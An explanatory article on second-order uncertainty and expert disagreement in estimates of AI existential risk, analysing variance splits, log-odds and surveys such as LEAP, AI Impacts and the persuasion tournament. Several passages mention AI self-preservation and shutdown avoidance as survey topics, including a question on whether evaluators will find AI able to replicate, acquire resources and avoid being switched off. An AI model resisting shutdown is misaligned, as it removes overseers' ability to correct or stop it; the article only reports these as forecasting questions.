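# Second-order uncertainty and expert disagreement in estimates of existential risk

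## What does it mean to put a probability distribution over expert opinions?

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. There are no past cases to count, so researchers who estimate the risk rely on judgement, and their estimates differ widely. An analyst can average the estimates, or keep the whole spread and treat it as a second-order distribution, meaning a probability distribution whose possible values are probabilities.

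Martin, Chrisman and Englander (2023) put a probability distribution over expert opinions about the risk from AI. In *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*, written for the Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) project, they observe that two AI experts may well answer the same question with 15% and 80%. It is uncommon for two meteorologists to differ that much over the chance of rain. They add that estimates in this field are poorly calibrated, meaning that the probabilities people state do not match how often things happen. For both reasons, they saw a need for an extra layer in their model. There, "the second order distribution represents the variation among expert opinion", while the first-order uncertainty is the uncertainty in the outcome.

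### The two layers

The lower layer consists of subjective probabilities, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that express how strongly a person believes something, given what they know. Someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at 10% would regard odds of nine to one against as fair. Martin and colleagues stress that such a number measures a degree of belief and does not estimate a quantity that exists in the world. A single expert's 10% fully expresses their first-order uncertainty, which is their uncertainty about whether the catastrophe happens.

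When there are several experts, a second-order distribution assigns weights to their different estimates. Suppose three experts put the risk at 1%, 10% and 60%, and an analyst has no reason to trust one more than another. The second-order distribution then has three spikes, each with a weight of one third. With more experts, an analyst often fits a smooth curve, as MTAIR did with the estimates of a group of reviewers.

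Such curves are usually fitted to log-odds rather than to the probabilities themselves. The log-odds, or logit, of a probability p is the natural logarithm of p/(1−p). It is zero at 50%, negative below that and positive above, and it has no upper or lower limit, which makes it easier to fit a bell-shaped curve to it. The three experts' estimates of 1%, 10% and 60% have log-odds of about −4.6, −2.2 and 0.4. On the probability scale, the first two experts are nine percentage points apart and the third is fifty points above the second. In log-odds, the two gaps are nearly equal, at 2.4 and 2.6. Both scales are valid, so whether the group is a pair with one outlier or three evenly spaced opinions depends on which scale is used.

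A Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly draws random values for a model's inputs and records the outputs, can show how the layers relate. In each run, the computer picks one of the three experts at random, then simulates whether the catastrophe happens using that expert's probability. In 30,000 runs, it will pick each expert about 10,000 times. Catastrophe will follow in about 100 of the runs with the 1% expert, 1,000 with the 10% expert and 6,000 with the 60% expert. That makes about 7,100 catastrophes, or 23.7% of runs, which is the average of the three estimates. Someone who sees only the outcomes can recover this average, but can't see the disagreement without a record of which expert the computer picked in each run.

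### How much of the uncertainty is disagreement?

One can put a figure on the share of each layer. Score the outcome as 1 if the catastrophe happens and 0 if it does not. For a person who gives it probability p, the variance of that score is p(1−p). This is largest at 50%, where it is 0.25, and it falls to zero when the person is certain either way. Sale, Hofman and colleagues (2023), in *Second-Order Uncertainty Quantification*, derive the split for a set of such probabilities. They are concerned with machine-learning systems that sort things into classes, but the algebra holds for any yes-or-no event. With m for the average probability:

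m(1−m) = average of p(1−p) + variance of p

The left side is the total variance. The average of p(1−p) is the within-expert part, the uncertainty that remains even after one has settled on a single expert. The variance of p is the between-expert part. For the three experts the numbers are these:

| Expert's probability p | Log-odds | p(1−p) | (p−m)² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | −4.60 | 0.010 | 0.051 |
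| 10% | −2.20 | 0.090 | 0.019 |
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.240 | 0.132 |
| Average: m = 23.7% | −2.13 | 0.113 | 0.067 |

The total variance is 0.237 × 0.763 = 0.181, which equals the sum of the two parts, 0.113 and 0.067, apart from rounding. Disagreement is the 0.067, or about 37% of the total.

If all three experts had instead said 23.7%, the average and the total variance of 0.181 would be the same, but the between-expert part would be zero. At the opposite extreme, 23.7% of a large group are certain of catastrophe and the rest are certain of survival. The average and total variance are again the same, but all of the variance comes from disagreement, because no member has any doubt. Most readers would want to know which kind of group they were dealing with, and they could not learn that from a report that gave only the average.

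For a yes-or-no event, the total depends only on m, so disagreement among the experts never adds to it and only changes how it is divided. For a given average, the more the experts disagree with one another, the more certain they must be, on average, about whether the event will happen.

Variance is also a weak measure of disagreement about small risks. If the most optimistic of the three experts lowered their estimate a hundredfold, from 1% to 0.01%, many people would call the new disagreement far deeper. But the between-expert variance would rise only from 0.067 to 0.069, and its share of the total from 37% to 38%. On the ordinary probability scale, the gap between 10% and 60% affects the variance far more than the gap between 0.01% and 1%. An analyst who cares about very small probabilities needs to look at the log-odds as well.

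Experts often forecast a quantity and not a yes-or-no event: a date, say, or a rate of growth. Each of them then supplies a whole distribution, with its own mean and its own variance, and the matching rule is:

total variance = average of the experts' variances + variance of the experts' means

Both rules are cases of the law of total variance, which economists have long applied to surveys of forecasters. *Uncertain and Asymmetric Forecasts* (Vansteenberghe, 2024) uses it on the European Central Bank's quarterly survey, in which around 60 forecasters assign probabilities to a fixed set of inflation ranges. The forecasters' own uncertainty makes up 73% of the total variance, and disagreement between them makes up the other 27%. Vansteenberghe warns that the split is exact only if everyone uses the same ranges. If the ranges differ, the mismatch is counted as disagreement.

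When experts forecast a quantity, disagreement does increase the total variance. Suppose two forecasters' distributions for inflation each have a standard deviation of one percentage point. If both expect 2%, the total variance is 1. If one expects 1% and the other 3%, it is 2, although neither forecaster is less certain. Disagreement and individual uncertainty can therefore change separately, and in real surveys they do. *Tolerable Inflation, Intolerable Uncertainty*, a 2026 paper on inflation forecasts, reports that as forecasts fall further below the central bank's target, forecasters disagree more while each remains as confident as before.

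### What the distribution is a distribution of

The three spikes at 1%, 10% and 60% could represent what experts say, a view about what the right probability would be given better evidence, or where one's own opinion could move. The arithmetic above doesn't determine which. The curve can look identical in all three cases, but it supports quite different conclusions in each.

A probability distribution over expert opinions can be read as a record of what experts say. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* gives an example from a survey that asked experts when it would be feasible to automate all tasks or occupations. The median expert thought this 20% likely by 2048, while a quarter of the experts gave it less than 1% by that year and another quarter gave it more than 60%. These figures describe the opinions of the people surveyed, so a reader can consistently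 accept them while believing that every expert is badly mistaken. Researchers can check the figures by asking more people of the same sort, but their value depends on who is chosen for the survey.

A distribution over the right probability is a bolder claim, and it may not have a clear meaning. Pearl (2013), in *Do We Need Higher-Order Probabilities and, If So, What Do They Mean?*, points out that no observation can confirm that the probability of a particular event was 10%, because once the event has happened or failed to happen, its probability is one or zero. The natural fix is to define the right probability as the one a competent judge would reach with better evidence, but then one has to say how much better. Pearl also notes that complete knowledge of a coin toss and its physics would leave hardly any room for probability, and the prediction would swing between 0 and 1 depending on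 the details assumed. Similarly, unlimited evidence about the future of humanity would concentrate the whole second-order distribution at 0 and 1. The definition therefore makes sense only if the evidence is limited in some way, such as to what a thorough review could assemble today.

Earthquake hazard engineers have written a limit of that kind into their procedures. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission asks that hazard studies for nuclear sites capture the "center, body, and range of technically defensible interpretations". Collecting the experts' first opinions would not meet that standard. The participants have to evaluate all the available data, models and methods that could be relevant to the site, then use the results to build models that include both a best estimate and its uncertainty. They must document their reasons, and independent reviewers follow the work throughout. The resulting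 distribution is supposed to represent the interpretations that the evidence can defensibly support, regardless of who holds them.

Turning a survey of expert opinions into a distribution for the true probability therefore requires an argument. Paaß (2013), in *Second Order Probabilities for Uncertain and Conflicting Evidence*, shows what that argument must contain. An outside investigator treats each expert's answer as a noisy measurement of the true probability. The investigator must first specify the noise, such as how likely an expert is to say 10% if the truth is 3%, or if it is 30%. The investigator also needs a prior distribution, which describes what seemed plausible before any expert had answered. Bayes' theorem then combines the two into a distribution for the true probability. The calculation is simple if the experts err independently, but Paaß notes that answers based on common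 information will not be independent.

The three experts' answers show how much the result depends on these assumptions. Suppose the investigator works in log-odds, starts with no preference for any value, and assumes that each answer equals the right log-odds plus independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 2.5, which is about the scatter of the three answers. The result centres on 11%, with roughly a two-thirds chance that the right probability lies between 3% and 33%. With 300 experts whose answers have the same average and scatter, the two-thirds range shrinks to between 9% and 12%, because independent errors cancel out, even though opinions are as spread out as before. So anyone who treats the spread of opinion as uncertainty about the right answer is rejecting independent errors, at least for a large group, and should say what they assume instead.

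Independence is hard to defend as an assumption about experts who read the same papers and talk to one another. If all 300 share a mistaken premise, the last 297 add next to nothing, and the right probability may lie outside the range of their estimates. Agreement can also mislead. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) contains a theoretical model of forecasters who observe a changing quantity at different times. In the model, as the whole group's information goes stale, the forecasts converge on the same long-run average, so disagreement falls while each forecaster's uncertainty rises.

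The remaining possibility is that the distribution describes how one's own opinion might change. Pearl takes this idea from the statistician Bruno de Finetti and illustrates it with two coins, an ordinary one and one from the basement of a dishonest gambler. The person about to bet on the gambler's coin gives an 80% chance that it is fair, a 10% chance that it lands heads 60% of the time, and a 10% chance that it lands heads 40% of the time. The probability of heads on the next toss is 50% for both coins, but learning more about the gambler's coin could shift its figure, and the variance of 0.002 in the second layer measures by how much. Pearl argues that people need no special faculty for having beliefs about beliefs, because an ordinary probability model already contains everything required. *Higher Order Probabilities* (2013) likewise argues that a single joint distribution can always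 replace the two layers, which raises the question of what the second layer is for.

How much an opinion "might" change depends on how far it would move under the various conditions that may in fact obtain, whether or not anyone will find out about them. Pearl considers a patient with a 10% chance of stomach cancer, based only on how common the disease is at that clinic. The doctor is unsure of the 10%, since a few questions could change it. If the patient refuses to answer, the estimate will stay at 10%, but nobody would say the doctor has become more confident in it.

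On this reading, the distribution depends on whose uncertainty it describes, whereas a census of the experts is the same for everyone. An analyst who thinks that exactly one of the three experts has a sound argument, but has no idea which, puts the risk at 23.7% today and can expect that estimate to end up at 1%, 10% or 60% after enough study. Another analyst, who has already worked through the arguments and sides firmly with the 1% expert, has a narrow distribution near 1%.

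Martin and colleagues use more than one of these readings. They use the fitted curve to give the probability that "an expert would conclude" that the risk exceeds a given level, which is a statement about what experts say. For users who enter their own estimates, they describe meta-uncertainty, their term for second-order uncertainty, as an indication of "how responsive your beliefs would be to new information". The model also lets a user put the spread found among the reviewers around a single person's estimate. That is a convenient default, but other people's disagreement is at best indirect evidence of how far one's own mind would change. The borrowed spread would be much too wide for the analyst who has already sided with the 1% expert.

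## How far apart are expert estimates of AI risk?

A survey can separate experts' own uncertainty from their disagreement with one another only if it asks each of them for more than a best guess. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) does this in many of its questions about the progress and effects of AI. The Forecasting Research Institute launched the panel in June 2025 and surveys its members about once a month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) covers the first three rounds, in which 339 experts took part: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists.

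The participants differed somewhat from the group the institute had invited. About 28% of participants had ties to effective altruism, a movement that studies how best to use resources to improve the world, compared with 14% of those invited. Only 8% worked at leading AI companies, compared with 18% of those invited. Murphy and colleagues weighted the answers to correct for such differences, which barely changed the overall results.

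### Forecasts of quantities

When LEAP asks about a quantity, each expert usually gives a 25th percentile, a median and a 75th percentile. LEAP asked, for example, what share of US work hours generative AI will assist in 2030. An expert who answers 9%, 18% and 28% sees a one-in-four chance that the share will be below 9%, an even chance that it will be below 18%, and a one-in-four chance that it will be above 28%.

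Three values do not determine a distribution, so Murphy and colleagues fit a standard curve to them. They use a beta distribution for quantities with both a lower and an upper limit, such as percentages, and a gamma distribution for quantities with a limit on one side only, such as amounts of investment. For each expert, they choose the curve that minimizes the sum of squared differences between its percentiles and the three answers. They call the weighted average of all the curves the pooled distribution. Drawing a value from it amounts to picking an expert at random and then drawing from that expert's curve. The law of total variance divides the pooled distribution's variance into a within-expert and a between-expert part.

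For work hours in 2030, the middle half of the pooled distribution runs from 7.3% to 34.6%, and its standard deviation is 22 percentage points. Each expert's own uncertainty accounts for 53% of the variance, and disagreement between experts accounts for 47%. These shares correspond to standard deviations of about 16 points for a typical expert's uncertainty and about 15 points for the disagreement.

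Across all questions of this type, disagreement between experts accounts for 51% of the variance, and each expert's own uncertainty accounts for the other 49%. The split varies by question. For the share of new drug sales that will come from AI-discovered drugs, disagreement falls from 59% of the variance for 2030 to 52% for 2040. For work hours, it rises from 35% for 2025 to 47% for 2030.

These percentages depend partly on the curves fitted to the experts' answers. Half of each expert's probability lies below the 25th percentile or above the 75th, and the experts did not say how far it extends. The choice of curve determines that, and variance is especially sensitive to values far from the mean. Murphy and colleagues warn that their results may be less reliable in the tails for this reason.

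They therefore also publish two ranges that do not require a curve. The middle half of the experts' median forecasts for work hours runs from 9% to 30%, which is a measure of disagreement. Individual experts typically gave lower and upper percentiles of 9% and 28%, which indicates how unsure each of them was. The two ranges are almost equally wide, so a roughly even split between disagreement and individual uncertainty is plausible on this question without any assumption about tails.

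Pooling the curves doesn't necessarily produce the best forecast. Murphy and colleagues cite earlier work showing that a mixture of well-calibrated forecasts is miscalibrated. The pooled distribution describes what the panel believes, and the 49% and 51% are a breakdown of that distribution.

### Why the even split does not apply to extinction

Experts answer a question about extinction with a single probability, so an analyst has no range to fit a curve to. When they forecast work hours, they can give a narrow or wide range, and its width provides information separate from their central guess.

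The rule for yes-or-no events still splits the variance, but the within-expert part is the average of p(1−p), which depends only on the probabilities the experts give. Someone who has studied the question for ten years and someone who is guessing both contribute 0.09 if they answer 10%.

The split also depends heavily on how likely the event is. If the three experts who put the risk at 1%, 10% and 60% gave estimates of 0.01%, 0.1% and 0.6% for a much rarer event, their estimates would differ by the same factors, but disagreement's share of the variance would fall from 37% to about 0.3%. A low share for a rare event therefore doesn't show that the experts agree, and it would be wrong to compare it with LEAP's 51%.

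### Forecasts of an AI catastrophe

LEAP's ninth round, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, asked about a catastrophe, caused by AI, that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. This is a lower bar than existential catastrophe, since humanity could recover from such a loss. The experts considered two scenarios for AI progress up to 2030. In the slow one, AI is merely a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks. The median forecasts, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), were these:

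| Catastrophe by the end of | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The gap between 2% and 10% shows how much the typical estimate depends on an assumption about AI progress, not how much people disagree with each other. Two experts who agree about the danger in each scenario could still give very different overall probabilities if one thinks rapid progress is likely and the other doesn't.

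The medians also don't measure how far apart the experts are within a scenario. A panel's median would be 10% if everyone answered 10%, but also if nearly half answered 0.1%, nearly half answered 60%, and one person answered 10%.

Some near-term estimates are much higher, partly because they define catastrophe differently. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study in which 272 experts answered the same questions over several rounds in late 2025. For 18 of 24 AI risks, they put the chance of catastrophic outcomes by 2030 above 10% if organisations and governments take no additional measures. LEAP's medians for the same year are 1% or less.

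However, a catastrophe in the Delphi study could mean a million deaths, $100 billion in damage, or an intangible harm such as the collapse of democratic norms, according to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*. LEAP's threshold is more than 800 million deaths at today's population. The Delphi figures are also means, which tend to be higher than medians for risks of this kind. The two sets of experts may therefore disagree much less than their headline numbers suggest.

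LEAP's results change in the same way when the threshold changes. The median expert gave a 62% probability that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median superforecaster, a generalist with a record of accurate short-run predictions, gave 70%. Superforecasters gave much lower probabilities of extinction than experts did in earlier studies, but they were no more optimistic than experts about harm on this smaller scale.

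### Why the mean is so much higher than the median

Individual experts' estimates of the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe span almost the entire range from 0% to 100%. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts Roman Yampolskiy, who puts it at 99%, with Yann LeCun, who considers it effectively zero. A large survey is needed to show how common such views are among researchers.

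In October 2023, the research group AI Impacts ran the largest survey. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the answers of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. They estimated the chance of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The survey is now three years old, but it shows the full distribution of opinion, which newer medians do not.

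Each respondent received one of three versions of the question at random, so no version has thousands of answers, although 95% of the sample answered one of the three, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods. The figures in the table come from the 2024 preprint of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, except for the last column, which shows the result of applying the rule for yes-or-no events to the means and standard deviations.

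| Version of the question | Answers | Median | Mean | Standard deviation | Width of the middle half | Disagreement's share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause the outcome | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 23 points | 19 points | 39% |
| Human inability to control AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 26 points | 29 points | 43% |
| Future AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 22.2 points | 19.9 points | 40% |

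In the first version, the mean is more than three times the median. Half of the answers were 5% or lower, so the lower half averages at most 5%, and the upper half must average at least 27% to bring the overall mean to 16.2%. The middle half of the answers spans about 19 percentage points. Since the lower quartile is between 0% and 5%, the upper quartile must be between 19% and 24%, which means about a quarter of these researchers put the risk at roughly one in five or more.

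The three experts at 1%, 10% and 60% show the same pattern on a small scale, with a median of 10% and a mean of 23.7%. If the highest estimate were 90% instead of 60%, the mean would rise to 33.7% and the median would stay at 10%. If the lowest were one in a million instead of 1%, the mean would fall only to 23.3%. The mean depends mostly on how high the high estimates are. This doesn't affect the median, so someone who hears only that the typical researcher says 5% would not guess that between 41% and 51% of respondents, depending on the version, gave at least 10%.

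The mean and the median are both accurate summaries, but they measure different things. The mean is the probability for someone who gives every respondent's estimate equal weight, while the median is the middle estimate among them. A report that gives only one can make the same survey sound alarming or reassuring.

The mean also changes more than the median when the question format changes. In another question, almost the whole sample was told to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, and to divide 100% among five outcomes from extremely good to extremely bad. The median probability for extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction, was again 5%, but the mean was only 9%. Wording also matters among the three extinction questions. Losing control of AI is one way AI advances could cause extinction, so extinction by that route cannot be more probable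 than extinction from AI advances overall, yet the question about control drew higher answers.

AI Impacts had asked two of these questions in 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. For the version about AI advances in general, the median was 5% in both years and the standard deviation went from 22 to 23 points. There is no sign that researchers' estimates moved closer together between the surveys, though the 2022 figure is based on only 149 answers.

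### Percentage points and log-odds

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, gave people months to think and argue, whereas survey respondents may answer in a minute or two. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that 169 people took part. They were superforecasters and experts on AI, nuclear war, biological threats or existential risk in general. They made their own forecasts and discussed the questions in teams, and the organisers paid bonuses for persuasive arguments and for predicting what other participants would say.

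The experts were not a representative sample of their fields. About 42% had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters.

Grace and colleagues quote the tournament's median probabilities that AI will cause human extinction by 2100. The 88 superforecasters gave 0.38%, the AI experts 3%, the nuclear and biological experts 2%, and the 15 general existential-risk experts 4.75%. Each median has a 95% confidence interval, such as 0.10% to 0.75% for the superforecasters and 0.49% to 10% for the AI experts. These intervals show how much the median might shift with a different sample of similar people, not how widely opinions varied. With enough participants, they would shrink to almost nothing, however deeply the participants disagreed.

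Individual answers were far more scattered. Among superforecasters, the highest estimate was about 100 billion times the lowest nonzero estimate, and some participants answered exactly zero. The AI experts' estimates ranged from about one in a thousand to near certainty, apart from two much lower answers.

How much the superforecasters disagreed depends on the scale. Half of them were at or below 0.38%, so in percentage points these 44 people were practically unanimous. In log-odds, the group's non-zero answers spanned at least 25, compared with only 5 for the range from 1% to 60%. An answer of exactly zero has no finite log-odds, so an analyst using that scale must leave it out or replace it with some small number, and either choice affects the result.

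The choice of scale can even reverse a comparison. In a smaller project, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the organisers chose 22 participants because they disagreed. The concerned group, all domain experts, put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group, mainly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. Existential catastrophe included extinction and unrecoverable collapse, such as a population that stays below one million for at least a million years. The organisers also asked for the probability that more than 60% of humans would die within a five-year period before 2100, and the medians were 32% and 1%. The gap on this second question is larger in percentage points (31 against about 20) but smaller as a ratio (32 against about 167). The table compares these gaps with some from the tournament.

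| Median forecasts for 2100 | Lower group | Higher group | Gap in percentage points | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament: extinction from AI | 0.38% | 3% | 2.6 | 2.1 |
| Tournament: extinction from nuclear war | 0.074% | 0.55% | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Tournament: extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% | 5 | 1.8 |
| Tournament: catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% | 11 | 0.9 |
| Collaboration: existential catastrophe from AI | 0.12% | 20% | 20 | 5.3 |
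| Collaboration: over 60% of humans die | 1% | 32% | 31 | 3.8 |

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* notes that experts and superforecasters were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war, measured in percentage points. For extinction, the two gaps are nearly identical in log-odds. Experts' estimates were about eight times the superforecasters' for AI and about seven times for nuclear war. The percentage-point gap is larger for AI mainly because both groups consider AI the more likely cause of extinction. In the collaboration, the gap is wider in percentage points but narrower in log-odds for the death of 60% of humanity than for existential catastrophe.

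Percentage points are the natural unit for expected losses. If a catastrophe would kill a fixed number of people, each added percentage point of probability raises the expected death toll by the same amount, and the difference between one in a million and one in a billion hardly changes it.

The difference between two people's log-odds measures how much evidence it would take to move one to the other's estimate. By Bayes' theorem, someone at 0.38% would reach 3% after seeing evidence about eight times as likely in a world headed for extinction as in one that is not. To get from 0.12% to 20%, the evidence would have to be about 200 times as likely. On that measure the two sides of the collaboration were very far apart, and neither moved substantially towards the other after arguing. Few participants in the larger tournament changed their minds either, even though the organisers paid them to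 persuade one another.

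## Why do the experts disagree so much?

Two people who give different probabilities may disagree about the future, may have answered different questions, or may hold nearly the same view but turn it into a number differently. An analyst who fits a curve to expert estimates needs to know which of these happened, because a fitted curve represents them all as disagreement about one event. The evidence for these causes is very uneven.

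### Different questions

*Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position* collects what public figures have said about "p(doom)", the informal name for a person's probability of an AI catastrophe. It comes with a warning that definitions of doom, time horizons and conditions vary between estimates. One person may be estimating the chance of extinction this century, and another the chance of any permanent loss of human control if someone builds superintelligent AI.

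Even forecasts from a single website can seem to contradict each other. *Is It So Much to Ask for a Nice Reliable Aggregated X-Risk Forecast?* lists several from Metaculus, a public forecasting site. Its users gave a 0.3% chance that humans go extinct before 2100, while their answers to another series of questions implied a 12% chance that the population falls by more than 95% by then. These figures are consistent only if about one such collapse in forty ends in extinction. The site's own prediction for the collapse, which combines users' forecasts differently, was under 4%.

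An early LEAP survey is a well-documented case of a misread question. It described slow, moderate and rapid progress in AI up to 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute first reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the rapid scenario. But the survey had asked what percentage of LEAP panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) points out that this question doesn't ask for a probability. Someone who expects 30% of the panel to choose the slow scenario should answer 30%, whether they are 51% or 99% sure of it.

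Suppose an expert gives the rapid scenario a 20% chance, and expects 90% of panellists to choose it if it happens and 10% if it doesn't. The expert's average forecast of the vote is 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 10% = 26%, but the most likely vote is 10%. So the same opinion could lead to an answer of 20%, 26% or 10%, depending on how the expert reads the question. The institute asked about the vote rather than the scenario itself because it wants to score the forecasts in 2030, and a vote is easier to check. It has since corrected the report to state that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. Readers can't tell from the correction how each respondent understood the question.

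Differences in definition can explain much of the gap between surveys, but less of the spread within a survey. The superforecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament all answered the same question about extinction from AI, and their answers still differed by many orders of magnitude.

### Familiarity with safety research

Another possible explanation is that sceptical experts don't know the arguments. Severin Field looked into this in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, a survey of 111 people with research or work experience in machine learning. Two-thirds were academics, about 16% worked in industry and 9% in AI safety. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had papers at a leading machine-learning conference, and about a tenth replied.

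Respondents rated how well they knew four concepts from AI safety and four from ordinary machine learning. They also rated their agreement with nine statements on a five-point scale. These statements measure concern only loosely. For example, 43% agreed that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI, but 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about such risks, so at least a fifth agreed with both.

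Respondents who expected future AIs to be tools without goals of their own were more likely to think that the risks are overstated and that humans can always switch off an AI that misbehaves. Those who expected advanced AIs to develop a drive for self-preservation were more likely to want researchers to worry about catastrophe. Field describes these as two worldviews, AI as a "controllable tool" and AI as an "uncontrollable agent".

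Correlated answers don't prove that there are two separate camps, because the answers would also correlate if experts were spread evenly along a line from unworried to very worried. The standard deviations for the nine statements range from 1.03 to 1.32. An even spread over the five options would give 1.41, and if half of the respondents had strongly agreed and half had strongly disagreed, the figure would be 2. The experts therefore did not gather at the two ends of the scale, though there could still be two milder camps, one at "agree" and one at "disagree".

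Respondents who knew more about AI safety concepts tended to be more concerned, but the link was weak. Only 21% had a fair or good knowledge of instrumental convergence, the idea that AIs with very different goals would share some sub-goals, such as avoiding being switched off. Another 63% had never heard of it or had heard only the name. The correlation between knowing the concept and agreeing that catastrophic risks are overstated was −0.23, which corresponds to about 5% of the variance in the answers. The contrast was sharper for scalable oversight, the study of methods for supervising AIs that are more capable than their supervisors. Among people who knew that concept, 15% thought humans could always turn an AI off, compared with 41% of the rest.

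Worried people have more reason to read safety research, so the correlation doesn't show that learning the concepts makes people worry. The few safety researchers in the sample knew the concepts and were much more concerned than everyone else, which would produce some correlation by itself. In an experiment, Field also gave each respondent one of four short texts at random. Three warned about AI or other powerful technologies, and the fourth was a news article that did not mention extinction. Answers shifted slightly towards concern, but the shift was not statistically significant. Only 87 people reached this part, and reading a short text is a weak test of what real familiarity would do.

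### Eight weeks of argument

The Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration gave sceptics much longer to absorb the arguments. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes the project, which brought together 11 sceptics and 11 concerned participants in April and May 2023. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts who had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the earlier tournament. For the concerned group, the organisers looked for AI safety researchers and well-informed generalists whom they expected to put the risk of existential catastrophe above 10%. They started with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project.

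The two groups debated on an online forum, and every two weeks each participant had a video call with someone from the other side. In these calls they summarised each other's views and then looked for questions that would change their minds. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31. These were their estimates of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100:

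| Group | Median | Mean | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics, before | 0.10% | 0.54% | 0.0000001% to 3% |
| Sceptics, after | 0.12% | 0.46% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned, before | 25% | 28.4% | 4% to 65% |
| Concerned, after | 20% | 23.8% | 2.4% to 55% |

The gap between the medians shrank by a fifth in percentage points, but by only 8% in log-odds, from 5.8 to 5.3. Persuasion accounts for only part of this narrowing, since three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates cited the political response to AI, which had grown after the release of GPT-4 that spring.

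Participants summarised the opposing arguments well, which Rosenberg and colleagues regard as moderate evidence against the idea that the sides simply misunderstood each other. It is weaker evidence about researchers who have never encountered the arguments, like many of Field's respondents. The organisers chose sceptics whose estimates had stayed below 1% after months in the tournament, so the selection probably excluded anyone the arguments easily persuade.

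### Near-term and long-term expectations

If the two sides differed mainly over what AI will do in the next few years, they should expect to agree more once those years have passed. To test this, the organisers and participants collected about 250 candidate questions about future events, most of which would have an answer by 2030. For the most promising questions, participants estimated how likely each event was and how high they would put the existential risk if it happened.

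The question that best reduced disagreement concerned METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. It asked whether METR or a similar group will find, by the end of 2030, that AI can replicate itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues work through the median pair of participants, whom they call Blake and Yael:

| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap |
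|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of such a finding | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Existential risk now | 0.2% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Risk if there is such a finding | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Risk if there is not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

A finding would widen the gap between Yael and Blake, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake hardly would. Without a finding, the gap would narrow. Given a combined probability of 22% for a finding, the gap should narrow by about one percentage point on average, or roughly 5% of the disagreement.

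Yael would not expect even that much narrowing. A person with consistent beliefs can't predict which way new evidence will move them, and Yael's two possible estimates, weighted by Yael's own probabilities, average exactly 22.9%. The expected narrowing appears only because the combined probability gives weight to Blake's view that a finding is less likely.

The answers to some questions would widen the gap. One question was whether at least three of five named AI alignment researchers, who try to make AIs pursue the goals people intend, will halve their own risk estimates by 2030. If they do, the concerned group would become much less worried. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered would not change their estimates either way.

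Near-term events may still matter more than these small effects suggest. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that no single question is likely to reduce a large disagreement by much. The researchers did not ask participants how they would react to several of these events together.

Both groups gave about a 90% chance that, by 2100, AI will surpass human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force that determines the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. Sceptics thought that some important tasks would still need people, that robots would lag behind software, and that society might choose not to deploy the most powerful systems. They also saw no compelling reason why an AI's goals would favour killing everyone.

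At a participant's suggestion, the organisers also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes from AI: extinction, the loss of half the population, or a fall in average well-being to below 4 on a ten-point scale.

| Median probability | Sceptics | Concerned | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% | 20% | 5.3 |
| Any of the wider set by 2100 | 7.6% | 35% | 1.9 |
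| Any of the wider set within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% | 0.4 |

The disagreement is widest when the question is only about extinction by 2100. Most of the gap disappears when the question includes other extremely harmful outcomes, and most of the rest disappears when it covers a longer period. The two sides have similar views on whether AI will eventually do enormous harm, but they disagree about how soon and about whether humanity would survive it.

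### Theory and precedent

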